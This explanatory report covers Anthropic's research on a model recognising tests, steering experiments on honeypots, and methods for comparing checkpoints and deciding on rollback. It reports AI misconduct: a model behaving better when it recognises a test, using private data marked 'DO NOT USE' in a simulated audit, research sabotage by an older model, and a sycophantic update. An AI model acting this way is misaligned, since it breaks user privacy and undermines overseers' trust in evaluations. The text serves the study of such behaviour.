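Anthropic compared feature activity in an early post-training checkpoint and the final model. On tests of misconduct, several of the features whose activity increased most related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase there did not just reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. Kutasov and colleagues' account suggests that the increase may have come from the model's training on many artificial situations of this kind.

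If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Excluding replies that mention a test is not enough, because a model could recognize one without saying so. To suppress the recognition itself, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to fiction or testing. They subtracted these one at a time while the model worked through 100 honeypots.

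The unaltered model mentioned a test in over 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misconduct rate to as much as 8% to 9%, although for most directions it was between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misconduct, which is good evidence that the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. In a separate simulated audit with one feature suppressed, the model used private user data marked "DO NOT USE" for training while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

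Anthropic points out that even the worst result, 9%, did not exceed the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4, about 11%. With 100 prompts, though, those rates are too close to tell apart, so on these honeypots the final model with its recognition suppressed may have been no better than its predecessor. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, since the 9% is the highest of 14 results. A test of research sabotage gives clearer evidence of improvement, since suppression raised the final model's misconduct from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. On a test involving financial crimes, the final model mentioned testing only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

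The early checkpoint helps to separate the two explanations. Suppression raised its misconduct more than the final model's, in some cases above the level of Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behavior in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests. That is plausible, but suppression removed nearly all mentions of testing from the early checkpoint and only reduced them in the final model. Some of the final model's better behavior could therefore still come from recognizing tests.

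There is no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, since Anthropic found no growth in features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Part of the improvement was probably real and part probably would not carry over to ordinary use, but nobody can say how large each part was. When comparing checkpoints, it makes sense to record how often each one mentions being tested. If that rate rises along with the good answers, the developer needs to test with more realistic questions before accepting the improvement.

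### Showing the new reasoning to the old model

When a model disagrees with a frozen earlier checkpoint, a researcher could also show the checkpoint the later model's reasoning and see whether its verdict changes. If it does, the later model may have identified something that the checkpoint overlooked but already treated as important. If the checkpoint interprets the reasoning correctly and still disagrees, training has more likely changed how much weight the model gives to different considerations.

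No published experiment seems to have tried this proposed test on moral questions with two checkpoints of one model. The closest is *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), in which one model's task was to change another's decision in morally ambiguous scenarios, whatever the merits of that decision. Other studies have passed reasoning between models on math, science and logic problems, and their results show several ways the test could go wrong.

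If the reasoning shown to the earlier model includes a verdict, the model might just copy it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models gradually longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning on competition math problems. When the weaker model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88% came before the text stated the answer. The researcher should therefore remove the verdict from the reasoning and let the earlier model think further before it answers.

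A model might also follow bad reasoning as readily as good. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026), models that read another model's reasoning reached the same conclusion on 80% to 97% of questions, depending on the benchmark. When the reasoning contained a deliberate error, the models changed 28% to 49% of the answers they had originally gotten right. They had been instructed to use the logic provided, which probably made them more compliant, but a changed verdict is still only evidence that the reasoning was persuasive, not that it was sound.

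An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous, because the earlier model may not have been able to follow the argument. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on weaker readers. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help those readers less. The pattern is loose, since the most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness to these readers but the third most accurate ranked first.

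Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because when training rewards only the final answer, nothing requires the reasoning to stay in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, call the resulting change language drift, which is separate from drift in judgments. They trained three small base models on grade-school math, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked examples. They then showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer.

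For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen already having most of the ability it needed, while the other two had to discover new behavior. Copies of Llama or Gemma trained by reinforcement with different random seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained on examples, so even a closely related model may have trouble. The study used one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but a checkpoint from before a long stage of reinforcement learning could plausibly have the same difficulty following the later model's reasoning.

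A usable version of the test would need controls for all of this:

1. Pick questions on which the two models reliably disagree, and remove the verdict from the later model's reasoning.
2. Ask the earlier model which verdict the reasoning supports. Discard the question if it can't tell.
3. Let it continue reasoning and give its own verdict, several times.
4. Repeat this with its own reasoning from another run, to see how often the verdict changes by chance.
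5. On questions with an undisputed answer that both models get right, have the later model argue for the wrong answer, and see how often the earlier model gives in.

Suppose the earlier model changes its verdict on 60% of the disputed questions after reading the later model's reasons, but on only 10% after rereading its own. If 55% of the bad arguments also change its verdict, it is merely suggestible. If only 5% do, the later model's reasons probably have some merit. The two models are related and could still share the same mistake, so human reviewers should check the reasons that changed the verdict.

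### Keep, investigate or roll back

Before running the comparison, the developer should decide which standard applies, how much drift is acceptable and who makes the decision. If a shift appears, the developer first confirms it on new questions, with reasoning off and on. People who don't know which model wrote which answer then compare the old and new answers with the standard. The remaining tests show whether the change also appears in the model's actions, in unfamiliar situations and in realistic cases.

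| Decision | Evidence | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Reviewers agree that the new answers follow the standard at least as well, and the change also appears in actions and on questions unlike the training data | Update the expected answers in the regression suite, and keep the old checkpoint |
| Investigate | The standard is silent, reviewers are divided, the improvement appears only on familiar tests or in one reasoning setting, or test recognition has risen | Hold the release or limit its use, and set a deadline and the evidence that would settle the question |
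| Roll back | Reviewers agree that the new answers breach the standard on something serious, or the deadline passes with a serious concern unresolved | Restore the previous version first, then look for the cause |

The default should depend on whether users already have the new model. Before release, waiting usually does little harm, so developers should keep the old version until they have evidence that the new one is better. After release, a rollback changes the model for users again and brings back the old model's faults. It is still the right choice when the harm is serious and the cause unknown, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because an investigation can take weeks while people keep using the model.

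Many releases will contain both damage and improvement. A new model might be more honest with customers and also more willing to give dangerous medical advice. Averaging the two shifts would be a mistake, because no gain in honesty makes up for advice that could injure someone. The developer can keep the old version in service, remove or replace the data that caused the damage, and train again from the last good checkpoint. The retrained model then needs the full comparison, including the questions on which the rejected version had improved.
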